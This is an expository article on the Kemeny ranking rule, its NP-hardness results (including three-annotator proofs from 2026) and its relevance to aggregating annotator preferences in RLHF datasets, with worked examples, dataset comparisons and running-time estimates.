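# Does the NP-hardness of Kemeny ranking matter when annotators' preferences are combined to train AI models?

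## The Kemeny rule, its hardness and the data used in preference training

The Kemeny rule combines several rankings of the same items into one. It selects the ranking that disagrees least with the originals, counting one disagreement for every pair of items that two rankings put in opposite order. Kemeny introduced the rule in *Mathematics without Numbers* (1959). Voting theorists have since studied it as an election method, and computer scientists have tried it on search results.

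A similar task comes up when companies train language models. People compare a model's answers and often disagree, but training requires a single verdict. The Kemeny rule seems a natural way to reach one, but computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard. Loosely, this means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Whether this is a good reason to avoid the rule depends on what the inputs look like.

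### Distances, margins and the majority graph

A *response* is an item in the ranking, usually a model's answer to a prompt. An *annotator* is a person or a model that compares or ranks responses. There are n annotators and m responses. A *profile* consists of the rankings that all n annotators give for one set of responses.

The *Kendall tau distance* between two rankings is the number of pairs of responses that they put in opposite order. The rankings A B C and C A B (best first) are at distance 2 because they differ on A against C and on B against C. The distance is also the fewest swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. In this example, two swaps move C from last place to first. A *Kemeny ranking* of a profile is a ranking with the smallest possible total distance to the annotators' rankings. A profile can have several Kemeny rankings.

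For a pair of responses, the *majority margin* is the number of annotators who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. If three of seven annotators rank the responses A B C, two rank them B C A and two rank them C A B, then five put A above B, and the margin of A over B is 5 − 2 = 3. The margin of B over C is also 3, and the margin of C over A is 4 − 3 = 1. Majorities therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no ranking can match all three majorities, although each annotator's own ranking is consistent. This is a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about voting in the eighteenth century.

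The *majority graph* has a point for each response and, for each pair without a tie, an arrow from the response the majority prefers to the other, weighted by the margin. A *feedback arc set* is a set of arrows whose reversal or removal leaves a graph without cycles. A ranking reverses the arrows that run from a lower response to a higher one, and these always form a feedback arc set because a ranking has no cycles.

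Finding a Kemeny ranking is the same problem as finding the lightest feedback arc set in this graph. The computer scientist Dominik Peters gives the short argument in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026). Look at one pair. If a ranking sides with the majority on it, the ranking disagrees with the minority, and the pair adds the size of the minority to the total distance. If the ranking sides with the minority, the pair adds the size of the majority, which equals the minority plus the margin. So each pair contributes at least its minority whatever the ranking, and the margin comes on top only where the ranking overrules the majority:

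total distance = (sum of all the minorities) + (sum of the margins of the reversed arrows)

The first term depends only on the profile, so minimising the total distance means minimising the weight of the reversed arrows. In the example the minorities are 2, 2 and 3, so every ranking has a total distance of at least 7. The total distances for the six possible rankings are as follows.

| Ranking | Majorities it overrules | Weight of reversed arrows | Total distance |
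|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | C over A | 1 | 8 |
| B C A | A over B | 3 | 10 |
| C A B | B over C | 3 | 10 |
| A C B | B over C, C over A | 4 | 11 |
| B A C | A over B, C over A | 4 | 11 |
| C B A | A over B, B over C | 6 | 13 |

The Kemeny ranking is A B C, with a total distance of 8. It places A above C even though four annotators prefer C to A, because theirs is the smallest of the three majorities.

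Cutting the lightest arrow is the best way to break a single triangle, but the choice is harder when cycles overlap. Suppose there are four responses. A beats B with a margin of 6, while B beats both C and D, and C and D both beat A, all with margins of 4. C and D tie. The triangles A B C and A B D share the arrow from A to B. Cutting the lightest arrow in each triangle removes a total margin of 4 + 4 = 8. Cutting the heavier shared arrow breaks both triangles and removes only 6, which gives the ranking B C D A. With hundreds of responses, an arrow can lie in thousands of cycles, so cutting one that isn't the lightest in a particular cycle may lower the total by breaking many others. No one has found a fast, general way to account for these interactions.

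The number of annotators hardly affects how hard the Kemeny ranking is to compute. Counting the margins takes time proportional to n × m² for n annotators and m responses, after which the original rankings can be discarded. Five responses produce ten margins whether seven annotators rank them or a million do.

### Why anyone would want this rule

The Kemeny rule is essentially the only ranking rule that combines neutrality, consistency and the Condorcet property. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved this in 1978, and Dwork, Kumar and colleagues cite the theorem in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (2001). Neutrality means that the rule treats all responses alike. Consistency means that if two separate groups of annotators produce the same ranking, merging the groups produces it too. The Condorcet property means that the rule follows majority preferences where they don't conflict,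 so a response that beats every other one comes first.

Dwork and colleagues also give a statistical argument for the Kemeny rule, taken from Young's later work. Suppose that a correct ranking exists and that annotators report noisy versions of it, getting each pair wrong with some fixed probability below one half. Then a Kemeny ranking is a most likely candidate for the correct one. This argument suits questions with a right answer, such as which of several summaries is most accurate. When annotators hold different values, there may be no correct ranking, and the case for Kemeny then has to rest on the 1978 theorem.

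### What NP-hardness means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.

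The yes-or-no version of the Kemeny problem is to decide, given a profile and a number b, whether some ranking has total distance at most b. This version is in NP because a proposed ranking can be checked quickly by adding up its distances. Finding such a ranking can be much harder. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem in NP, including many scheduling, routing and packing problems for which decades of work have produced none. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is *NP-complete*.

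NP-hardness is a limited claim in three ways. First, it concerns what happens as the number of responses grows without limit. For any fixed number of responses m, there are m! rankings (m × (m − 1) × … × 1), and trying them all takes time that grows only with the number of annotators. That may still take a long time, since 20 responses have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, but there are much better methods than trying every ranking, and NP-hardness implies nothing about 20 responses in particular. Second, it concerns the worst profile of each size, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm that solves all but a tiny fraction of profiles within a second. Third, it concerns exact minimisation, so there may still be fast algorithms that come close to the minimum.

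The practical conclusion also assumes that P differs from NP. If the two classes were equal, Kemeny would have a polynomial-time algorithm. P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, when 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported on a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic had published that month. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls this the algebraic analogue of P versus NP. The proof concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials, and it does not decide the original question. 张 cites the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade, who said that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods.

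### The hardness results from 1989 to 2005

Kemeny wrote more than a decade before anyone defined NP-completeness, so the difficulty of computing his rule was not yet a precise question. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) made the question precise in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*. Their best-known example is a voting rule by Lewis Carroll, for which they showed that deciding whether a given candidate has won is NP-hard. Peters also credits them with showing that the Kemeny rule is NP-hard.

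The NP-hardness of Kemeny ranking can be proved using feedback arc sets. Finding the smallest feedback arc set in an arbitrary directed graph is NP-hard, so it is enough to show that every such graph is the majority graph of some profile. A construction behind a 1953 theorem by David McGarvey does this. For each arrow from A to B, the construction adds two annotators. One ranks A first, B second, and then all the other responses in some order. The other ranks those other responses in reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both annotators prefer A to B, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. The majority graph of the resulting profile is the original graph, with a margin of 2 on each arrow and ties everywhere else. A fast algorithm for Kemeny would therefore also be a fast way to find the smallest feedback arc set of any directed graph.

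The proof uses unusual annotators, who come in pairs that agree about one comparison and contradict each other about all the rest. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because a worst-case result requires only one bad profile of each size, but it is a reason for caution when applying the theorem to real annotators.

Bartholdi and colleagues also suggested a family of "impracticality theorems", under which any fair voting scheme must "in the worst-case, require excessive computation". Young and Levenglick's theorem shows how such a result can arise. If only the Kemeny rule satisfies neutrality, consistency and the Condorcet property together, then anyone who insists on all three must accept an NP-hard computation. Giving up one of these properties allows rules that are easy to compute.

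McGarvey's construction uses two annotators per arrow, so the number of annotators grows with the graph. The problem might still be easy with only a few annotators. This possibility mattered to Dwork and colleagues because they wanted to merge search engine results, a task with few judges (they counted at least 24 general-purpose search engines in February 2001) and a very large number of pages. They proved that the problem is NP-hard with four rankings and with any larger even number.

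Their proof places an extra point in the middle of every arrow, which leaves the size of the smallest feedback arc set unchanged. It then constructs four rankings. Two put each original point ahead of the midpoints of the arrows that leave it, and the other two put each original point behind the midpoints of the arrows that enter it. Within each pair, one ranking otherwise reverses the order of the other, so comparisons between points not joined by an arrow cancel. The resulting majority graph has exactly the arrows of the modified graph, each with a margin of 2, and the total distance from any ranking to these four is a fixed amount plus 2 for every arrow it reverses. (The published proof had a small slip, which Biedl, Brandenburg and Deng repaired in 2009.) Adding any ranking together with its exact reverse extends the proof from four annotators to six, since the two change no margin.

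With two annotators the problem is trivial, because either annotator's ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Dwork and colleagues left the case of three annotators open, and Peters proved it hard in July 2026.

According to a remark in the 2001 paper, the Kemeny problem is the feedback arc set problem when each annotator compares only two responses, with each comparison treated as an arrow between them. Its hardness follows immediately, because the feedback arc set problem is known to be NP-hard. Collecting pairwise comparisons instead of full rankings therefore does not remove the hardness in the worst case.

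Someone who trains a model may need only the best response, not the full ranking. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel (2005), in *The complexity of Kemeny elections*, studied the problem of deciding whether a given response comes first in some Kemeny ranking. This is no easier than finding a full ranking. To confirm that response A wins, one has to find a ranking with A on top and know that no other ranking has a smaller total distance. Hemaspaandra and colleagues showed that the problem is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could send one batch of questions to an imaginary helper who answers any question in NP. For the Kemeny problem, the algorithm asks, for every number b, whether some ranking has total distance at most b and whether some ranking with A on top does. A is a winner if the smallest b with a "yes" is the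 same for both questions.

Even checking an answer is hard in general. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021) proved in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* that deciding whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete. A better ranking is enough to disprove the claim that a ranking is Kemeny, but nobody knows a kind of evidence for confirming it that is always short and quick to check.

### Worst case, average case and semi-random

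All of these theorems belong to *worst-case* analysis, which measures how long an algorithm takes on the hardest profile of each size. *Average-case* analysis puts a probability distribution on profiles and measures the time for a typical draw. The result can depend heavily on the distribution, so a claim that Kemeny is "easy on average" has to specify which one is meant. Under *Impartial Culture*, every annotator draws a ranking uniformly at random, so two annotators agree only by chance. In a *Mallows model*, each ranking is a random distortion of one central ranking, with rankings further from the centre less likely, and annotators may agree a great deal. *Semi-random* analysis combines the two approaches by letting an adversary pick a distribution for each annotator, usually within some limits, and then drawing the actual rankings at random. Because the adversary doesn't control every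 comparison, a hardness proof has to hold despite some noise that might disrupt the exact cancellations in McGarvey's construction.

Experiments also suggest that the best method depends on how much annotators agree. Ali and Meila, in *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms. They found that problems in practice fall into regimes of strong, weak and no consensus, recommended different methods for each, and proposed a quick test to tell which regime a problem is in. Their classification is empirical and proves nothing about running times, but it suggests that someone with a preference dataset should measure how much the annotators agree before worrying about NP-hardness.

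### How preference training uses comparisons

The standard form of preference training for language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe how developers first fit a reward model to pairwise preferences from many crowdworkers and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model against it.

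Preference training data is a list of comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one, and the dataset records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Some projects show more than two responses at a time. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), for example, asked annotators to choose among four, though later projects moved to pairs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that when annotators rank a longer list, developers often split the ranking into pairs before training, which turns a ranking of four responses into six comparisons.

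The *reward model* is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers usually fit it with the *Bradley-Terry loss*, a logistic loss that rewards score differences which predict the annotators' choices. The language model then learns to write responses that score well, with a penalty for straying from the model it started as:

objective = average score − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model

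The number β sets how strongly training favours high scores. When β is large, a small difference in score can shift a lot of probability from one response to another. Halpern and colleagues warn that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward model can grow during this training, which is one reason the method of turning annotators' disagreements into scores matters.

This standard procedure does not compute a Kemeny ranking. Developers either include conflicting comparisons directly in the loss or first take a majority vote on each pair and train on the results. For the seven annotators above, the vote yields three labels, A over B, B over C and C over A. These labels omit the size of each majority, so training lacks the one fact that would break the cycle, which is that C's majority over A is much the smallest. No scoring function can satisfy all three labels, because if A scores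 higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C.

So the NP-hardness of Kemeny ranking doesn't slow down any standard pipeline. It matters, if at all, as a reason not to adopt the rule. Halpern and colleagues observe at length that the usual methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth, and this is the reason to consider the Kemeny rule at all. When annotators disagree because their values differ, fitting a reward model amounts to choosing a voting rule, and a developer might prefer to choose that rule deliberately.

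Preference data have a suitable form for the Kemeny rule. Kemeny needs only the number of annotators who prefer each response in each pair, and most of the methods in the survey by Halpern and colleagues take the same kind of input. Coverage is a bigger problem. Real datasets contain a sparse selection of comparisons, and a ranking of the responses in a dataset assigns no score to responses the language model has yet to write, so Kemeny cannot replace the reward model. A developer could apply it before fitting the reward model, to settle the annotators' disagreements about each prompt separately, and then m is only the number of responses to one prompt. Alternatively, the developer could build the Kemeny objective into the fitting and look for the reward model that contradicts the fewest comparisons, but then the computation has to deal with the whole dataset at once.

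## Two to nine responses per prompt

If a developer settles annotators' disagreements one prompt at a time, the time needed to compute a Kemeny ranking depends on how many responses the annotators saw for that prompt, which is usually two. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) still used this format in October 2026. Its 87 participants read two responses side by side and marked on a five-point scale which one they would rather receive.

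InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, is a well-known exception. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI chose this format to collect comparisons faster, since ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, but to save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's judgment for most comparisons.

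Lists stay short partly because responses take time to read. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of long research reports, and their instructions suggested spending 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. At that pace, one person would need six to nine hours to compare all 36 pairs among nine reports.

### Annotators per item and published labels

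Datasets differ more in how many people judge each item. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of the 10,461 pairs, according to *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026). Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. In Community Alignment, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), annotators saw four responses and picked only their favourite. That paper also describes HH, Anthropic's 2022 dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, which has one annotator per prompt.

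| Dataset | Year | Responses per item | Annotators per item | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 4 to 9, ranked | Mostly 1 | One contractor's ranking |
| HH | 2022 | 2 | 1 | Not separated by annotator |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 2 | 4 | Majority vote; individual labels also available |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 2 | 3 to 5 | Rounded average of three |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 4, favourite marked | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Individual |
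| DeepResearch report pairs | 2026 | 2 | At least 3 | Majority vote |

Merged labels omit the size of each majority, so it matters whether a dataset also publishes the individual labels. HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference, originally included only merged scores. With *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later released the individual annotations for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, records each annotator's judgments separately, but Jha points out that it assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same responses.

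Such overlap seems to be rare in ordinary training data. To imitate "typical RLHF data collection", *ResponseRank* (2025) kept only one of MultiPref's four annotations per pair, chosen at random. Researchers who want overlap sometimes have to add it themselves. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), annotators made about three new judgments for each of 1,400 conversations from HH.

### Why most of these datasets have no cycles

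With two responses, the Kemeny rule is a majority vote, because there is only one pair to order and the majority's order has the smaller total distance from the annotators' rankings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives majority rule and Condorcet ranking as examples of how developers might merge annotations, but the two are the same when there are only two responses.

Extra annotators don't complicate this. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) show two pairs of summaries that each received 22 votes. The votes on one pair split 22 to 0, so the Kemeny ranking has a total distance of zero. The votes on the other split 11 to 11, so both orders have a total distance of 11 and both are Kemeny rankings.

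Ties like this cause more trouble in pair data than computation does. Jha compared the verdicts of MultiPref's two experts with those of its two crowdworkers, and either group can split one to one. The two groups picked opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the pairs, depending on the convention for breaking such ties. The Kemeny rule doesn't break them because both orders satisfy it.

HelpSteer3-Preference averages annotators' scores instead of taking a majority vote, which changes the result in close calls. Annotators give a score from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree best, discard the pair if these still differ by more than two points, and round the average. Suppose two annotators answer −1 and one answers 1. A majority vote would pick the first response, but the average is −1/3, which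 rounds to a tie, and ties aren't used in reward-model training. The same happens to every two-to-one split that passes the filter, because scores with opposite signs can lie within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. Reward models are therefore trained only on pairs for which all three retained annotators preferred the same response.

A large number of pairs doesn't make the problem harder either. If each response appears in only one pair, the majority graph consists of separate pieces with at most one arrow each. HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 pairs and so about 81,000 responses, but finding a Kemeny ranking of all of them would take only 40,476 majority votes. A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt, joined by a ring of comparisons. MultiPref comes a little closer to meeting that condition, since its pairs cover only 5,323 prompts according to *ResponseRank*,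 but it still averages only about two pairs per prompt, fewer than the three that the smallest cycle needs.

Majority preferences in Community Alignment cannot form a cycle, even though it has four responses per prompt and many annotators, because the annotators mark only a favourite. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that this leaves the other three responses unordered. An annotator who picks C or D expresses no preference between A and B, so the margin of A over B is the number of annotators who picked A minus the number who picked B. Sorting the responses by how many annotators picked them therefore agrees with the majority on every pair and immediately gives a Kemeny ranking, even with 400 responses.

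When only one annotator ranks the responses to a prompt, that ranking is also the Kemeny ranking, because its distance from itself is zero. This is true of most of the InstructGPT data and of PRISM, where one participant gives each response a score from 1 to 100.

In the remaining case, several people order the same three or more responses, which rarely happens in public data. The closest dataset is Infinity-Chat, from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which has 15 responses to each of 50 prompts and 25 annotators for each response. A developer could collect such rankings by, for example, asking several contractors to rank each of InstructGPT's lists.

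### Computing an exact Kemeny ranking

The simplest method is to try every order. Four responses have only 24 orders. Nine responses have 9! = 362,880, and the total distance of each order is a sum over 36 pairs, so the search takes about 13 million additions. An ordinary computer does this in well under a second.

*Dynamic programming* over subsets is faster for longer lists. It solves the problem for small sets of responses first and reuses those answers for larger ones. Let d(a, b) be the number of annotators who prefer b to a, which is the price of placing a above b. For a set S of responses, let best(S) be the smallest total distance when only pairs inside S count. If S has a single response, best(S) is zero. Otherwise some response has to come first, and the method tries each one:

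best(S) = minimum over a in S of [ best(S without a) + sum of d(a, b) over every other b in S ]

The recurrence works because putting *a* first adds the same number of disagreements with the annotators' preferences however the responses below it are ordered, since *a* ranks above all of them either way. The method can therefore keep only the best order for the remaining responses.

Take the seven annotators from the earlier example, of whom three rank the responses A B C, two rank them B C A and two rank them C A B. The best totals for two responses are 2 for {A, B}, 2 for {B, C} and 3 for {A, C}. With all three responses, there are three choices for first place:

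- A first costs 2 + 4 = 6 against B and C, plus 2 for ordering B and C, which makes 8.
- B first costs 5 + 2 = 7, plus 3 for ordering A and C, which makes 10.
- C first costs 3 + 5 = 8, plus 2 for ordering A and B, which makes 10.

The minimum is 8, from the ranking A B C, just as in the full list of six rankings.

A set of m responses has 2^m subsets. Each subset has at most m candidates for first place, and scoring each candidate takes at most m additions, so the total is about 2^m × m² steps. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (Bredereck, 2010) gives the running time as 2^m × m² × n, where n is the number of annotators. The factor n drops out of the main computation once a program has tallied the annotators' preferences for each pair of responses. The times below assume a billion steps per second.

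| Responses (m) | Orders to try (m!) | Steps with subsets (2^m × m²) | Time with subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 362,880 | 41,472 | 0.04 milliseconds |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 0.4 seconds |
| 30 | 2.7 × 10³² | 9.7 × 10¹¹ | 16 minutes |
| 64 | 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ | 7.6 × 10²² | 2.4 million years |

A developer has to repeat the computation for every prompt, but the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of prompts. Ranking nine responses for each of 33,000 prompts takes about 1.4 billion steps, or a second or two. With 20 responses per prompt, it would take a single processor about four hours, and with 30, about a year.

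Memory also limits the method, because it stores a number for every subset of the responses. At four bytes per number, 30 responses need about 4 gigabytes and 40 need about 4 terabytes. The method therefore stops being practical at roughly 30 responses, or closer to 20 for a large dataset.

Real programs can be much slower than these counts suggest, though they can still rank nine responses quickly. Bredereck tested a C++ implementation on random profiles with 200 annotators. It took 0.058 seconds for nine responses, 11 seconds for 14 and 488 seconds for 17. On results from Formula One seasons, with drivers in place of responses and races in place of annotators, it took a few hours for 20 drivers and a few days for 26 or 28. Based on the step counts, the increase between 14 and 17 responses should be far smaller, so the implementation and the hardware of the time probably explain much of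 the delay.

No exact method with a better guarantee than 2^m was known in February 2025. *Exponential-Time Approximation (Schemes) for Vertex-Ordering Problems* (Bentert, Fomin and colleagues, 2025) described beating it as a long-standing open problem for feedback arc sets. The paper also gave faster algorithms that come within any chosen percentage of the minimum, but these are unnecessary for short lists.

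### Why a fixed list length removes the hardness

If lists have at most nine responses, the main computation takes at most 41,472 steps, however many annotators or prompts there are. NP-hardness concerns lists that grow without limit, so it doesn't contradict this. For example, Dwork and colleagues' proof for four annotators uses one response for each point of a directed graph and one for each arrow. Nine responses can represent a graph with four points and five arrows, whose smallest feedback arc set a person can find by hand. A graph with 100 points and 1,000 arrows would need a list of 1,100 responses.

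A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if its running time grows faster than polynomially only in one chosen quantity, the parameter. Kemeny ranking is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of responses, so limiting the responses guarantees an easy computation. It isn't fixed-parameter tractable in the number of annotators unless P equals NP, because Dwork and colleagues proved it NP-hard with four annotators and Peters proved it NP-hard with three.

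The case for ignoring NP-hardness at nine responses depends on 41,472 steps being a small number. A limit of 1,000 responses would also make the number of steps a constant in the formal sense, but that constant would exceed 2^1000.

### Larger groups scored by AI judges

Some training methods generate many more responses per prompt than a person would want to read. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for instance, samples a group of responses, often 8 to 64. A reward model or an AI judge scores each response, and GRPO rewards it according to how its score compares with the group's average.

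Usually this leaves nothing for the Kemeny rule to resolve. If one judge scores each response, sorting the scores produces a ranking, and sorting 64 scores is trivial. In their GRPO experiments, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a judge compare each new response with a candidate response from the dataset. Comparisons with one fixed response can't form a cycle either, because the new responses are never compared with each other.

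The problem returns if several judges rank the same group, or if one judge compares the responses pair by pair, because a single judge's pairwise answers may not fit any ranking. The three open-weight models that Jha tested reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. Their verdicts therefore depend partly on presentation and could well contain cycles. A group of 64 responses has 2,016 pairs, so there are many chances for cycles to occur.

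The resulting problem gets harder as the group grows. For 16 responses, dynamic programming takes about 17 million steps, or a fiftieth of a second. For 32, it takes more than an hour and about 17 gigabytes of memory per prompt, which is too slow for a training run that processes thousands of prompts. For 64, dynamic programming is infeasible, and a developer would need the integer programming and data reduction methods designed for longer lists.

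## Three annotators who split two to one

Two proofs from July 2026 show that, unless P equals NP, the Kemeny rule is hard to compute for long lists of responses even when only three annotators or AI judges rank them. A developer therefore can't make the rule practical for lists of any length just by keeping the panel small. Three is a common panel size, used in HelpSteer3-Preference and the DeepResearch report pairs. One of the proofs also shows that the problem becomes easy when more than two thirds of the annotators agree on every pair.

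### Why three rankings took 25 years

The problem is trivial with one or two annotators. With two, each pair they disagree on adds one to the total distance however the ranking orders it, so the Kemeny rankings are those that keep the order of every pair they agree on. If the two annotators rank the responses in opposite orders, every ranking is a Kemeny ranking.

Dwork and colleagues' 2001 NP-hardness proof for even numbers of rankings makes irrelevant comparisons tie, so it doesn't extend to odd numbers. With an odd number of annotators, every pair of responses has a majority, and a proof has to account for all of these majorities.

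McGarvey's construction can produce any majority graph, but it needs many annotators. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, worked out how few annotators could produce the graphs used in existing hardness proofs. Seven were enough for the Kemeny rule. Adding pairs of opposite rankings, as in the even case, extended the hardness result to every odd number above seven. Only three and five remained open, and a hardness proof for three would also cover five.

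Three annotators are much more limited. They can produce every pattern of majorities on up to seven responses, but on eight responses they cannot produce 96 of the 6,880 possible patterns, and on long lists they cannot produce most patterns. Deciding whether they can produce a given pattern is NP-complete, as Brandt and Frank proved in *Recognizing k-inducible Digraphs is NP-complete* (November 2026), and the same is true for every larger fixed number of annotators. Anyone proving hardness for three rankings therefore has to design the graph and the rankings together, because an arbitrary graph may not match the majorities of any three rankings.

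Peters published such a design in July 2026. OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found it, and Peters simplified it with some help from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Madarasi independently proved the same theorem with a different construction in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026), which was nearly finished when Peters's paper appeared. Kemeny ranking is therefore easy for one or two annotators and NP-hard for every fixed number of three or more.

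### Peters's reduction from Max Cut

Max Cut is the problem of dividing the vertices (points) of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges. In general, deciding whether some division cuts at least k edges is NP-complete. Peters's construction turns a graph into three rankings, and a Kemeny ranking of those three gives a best division. A fast algorithm for Kemeny ranking with three annotators would therefore also solve Max Cut quickly.

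In the construction, the annotators split two to one on every pair of responses. Every margin is therefore 1, so a Kemeny ranking is one that disagrees with the majority on the fewest pairs.

**The vertices.** Each vertex of the graph becomes six blocks of responses, called A to F. Each block contains M responses, where M is a very large number. The three annotators order the blocks like this:

| Annotator | Order of the six blocks |
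|---|---|
| 1 | A E F B C D |
| 2 | B D F A C E |
| 3 | C D E A B F |

The majorities follow the alphabet with three exceptions: D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. These exceptions create cycles. D beats A, A beats B and B beats D. Likewise E, B and C form a cycle, and so do F, C and D. Any order has to overrule at least one majority in each of these cycles, and no two of them share a pair, so any order overrules at least three majorities.

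Of the 720 possible orders, exactly two get by with three:

- A B C D E F overrules D over A, E over B and F over C.
- D A E B F C overrules B over D, C over D and C over E.

These two orders stand for the two sides of the cut. A vertex belongs to group L if its blocks appear in alphabetical order, and to group R if they appear in the order D A E B F C.

The blocks force a Kemeny ranking to use one of the two orders for every vertex. Overruling the majority between two blocks means overruling M × M majorities between individual responses. Overruling a fourth pair of blocks would add another M² overruled majorities, and M is so large that no reduction elsewhere could offset them. With more annotators, a proof could get the same effect from large margins. Three annotators can produce only margins of 1 and 3, so the construction uses many near-identical responses as weights.

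**The edges.** The construction so far does not favour one division over another. For each edge, it now adds two single responses, x and y. Suppose the edge joins vertices i and j, with i < j. The majorities rank x and y below the blocks of all vertices before i and above the blocks of all vertices after j. Between i and j, they rank x and y above the blocks in the first half of the interval and below those in the second half. As x moves down the ranking, the number of overruled majorities falls until x reaches vertex i, rises until the midpoint, falls again until vertex j, and then rises. There are two low points, one at each end of the edge, and the comparisons with all the other vertices overrule the same number of majorities at both. Which of the two is better for x therefore depends only on how the blocks at i and j are ordered.

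At vertex i, block A beats x, and x beats B, C, D, E and F. If the blocks are in alphabetical order, x can go immediately after A without overruling any majority. In the order D A E B F C, block D comes before A, so x has to go either above A or below D. Either way it overrules the majority on one block, which adds a penalty of M. At vertex j the majorities differ, but the penalty is again zero if the vertex is in L and M if it is in R.

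The response y has the opposite effect. The majority prefers blocks A, B, E and F of vertex i to y, and prefers y to C and D. If the blocks are in alphabetical order, any position for y goes against the majority on at least two of them. In the order D A E B F C, placing y just before C goes against the majority only on D. The counts are the same for vertex j.

A Kemeny ranking places x and y each at whichever end of the edge adds less disagreement, so the disagreement an edge adds depends on the groups of its two vertices as follows.

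| Groups of the two vertices | Cost of x | Cost of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in L | 0 | 2M | 2M |
| Both in R | M | M | 2M |
| One in each | 0 | M | M |

An edge that runs between the groups saves M. Comparisons between the edge responses themselves also cost something, but there are so few of them that they add less than M in total. With c cut edges, the best ranking for a given division satisfies

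overruled majorities = (a constant for the graph) − c × M + (a remainder smaller than M)

A division that cuts one more edge always leads to a lower total, so the Kemeny ranking must encode a largest cut.

Three annotators can produce these majorities because a different one casts the deciding vote at each important place. Annotators 1 and 3 list the vertices from first to last and annotator 2 lists them from last to first, so the majority order is first to last. Inside each block, annotators 1 and 2 agree on an order and annotator 3 reverses it.

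Annotator 1 places x and y among the blocks of vertex i, in the order A x E F B y C D. Annotator 3 places them among the blocks of vertex j, in the order C D y E A B x F. Annotator 2 places them in the middle of the blocks of the vertex halfway between i and j. Annotator 2 ranks x above all the blocks of vertex i and annotator 3 ranks it below all of them, so their votes cancel and annotator 1 decides how x compares with those blocks. At vertex j, annotators 1 and 2 cancel and annotator 3 decides. At the halfway vertex, annotators 1 and 3 cancel and annotator 2 decides. Although each annotator's ranking is consistent, the majority votes of the three produce the whole system of cycles.

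### The size of the constructed instances

Peters's proof sets M = 1000(v + 1)⁴ for a graph with v vertices and uses 6M responses per vertex. For seven vertices, M is 1000 × 8⁴ = 4,096,000, so the list has 7 × 6 × 4,096,000 responses, or about 172 million.

That graph has at most one edge. The proof requires joined vertices to be an even number of places apart in the numbering, and at least six, so that there is a midpoint with enough room on either side. Among seven vertices, only the first and last satisfy this. Any other graph can use isolated vertices as spacers, since they don't affect the cut, but each one adds six blocks. A graph of seven vertices, all joined to each other, would spread over 37 positions and need about 460 billion responses.

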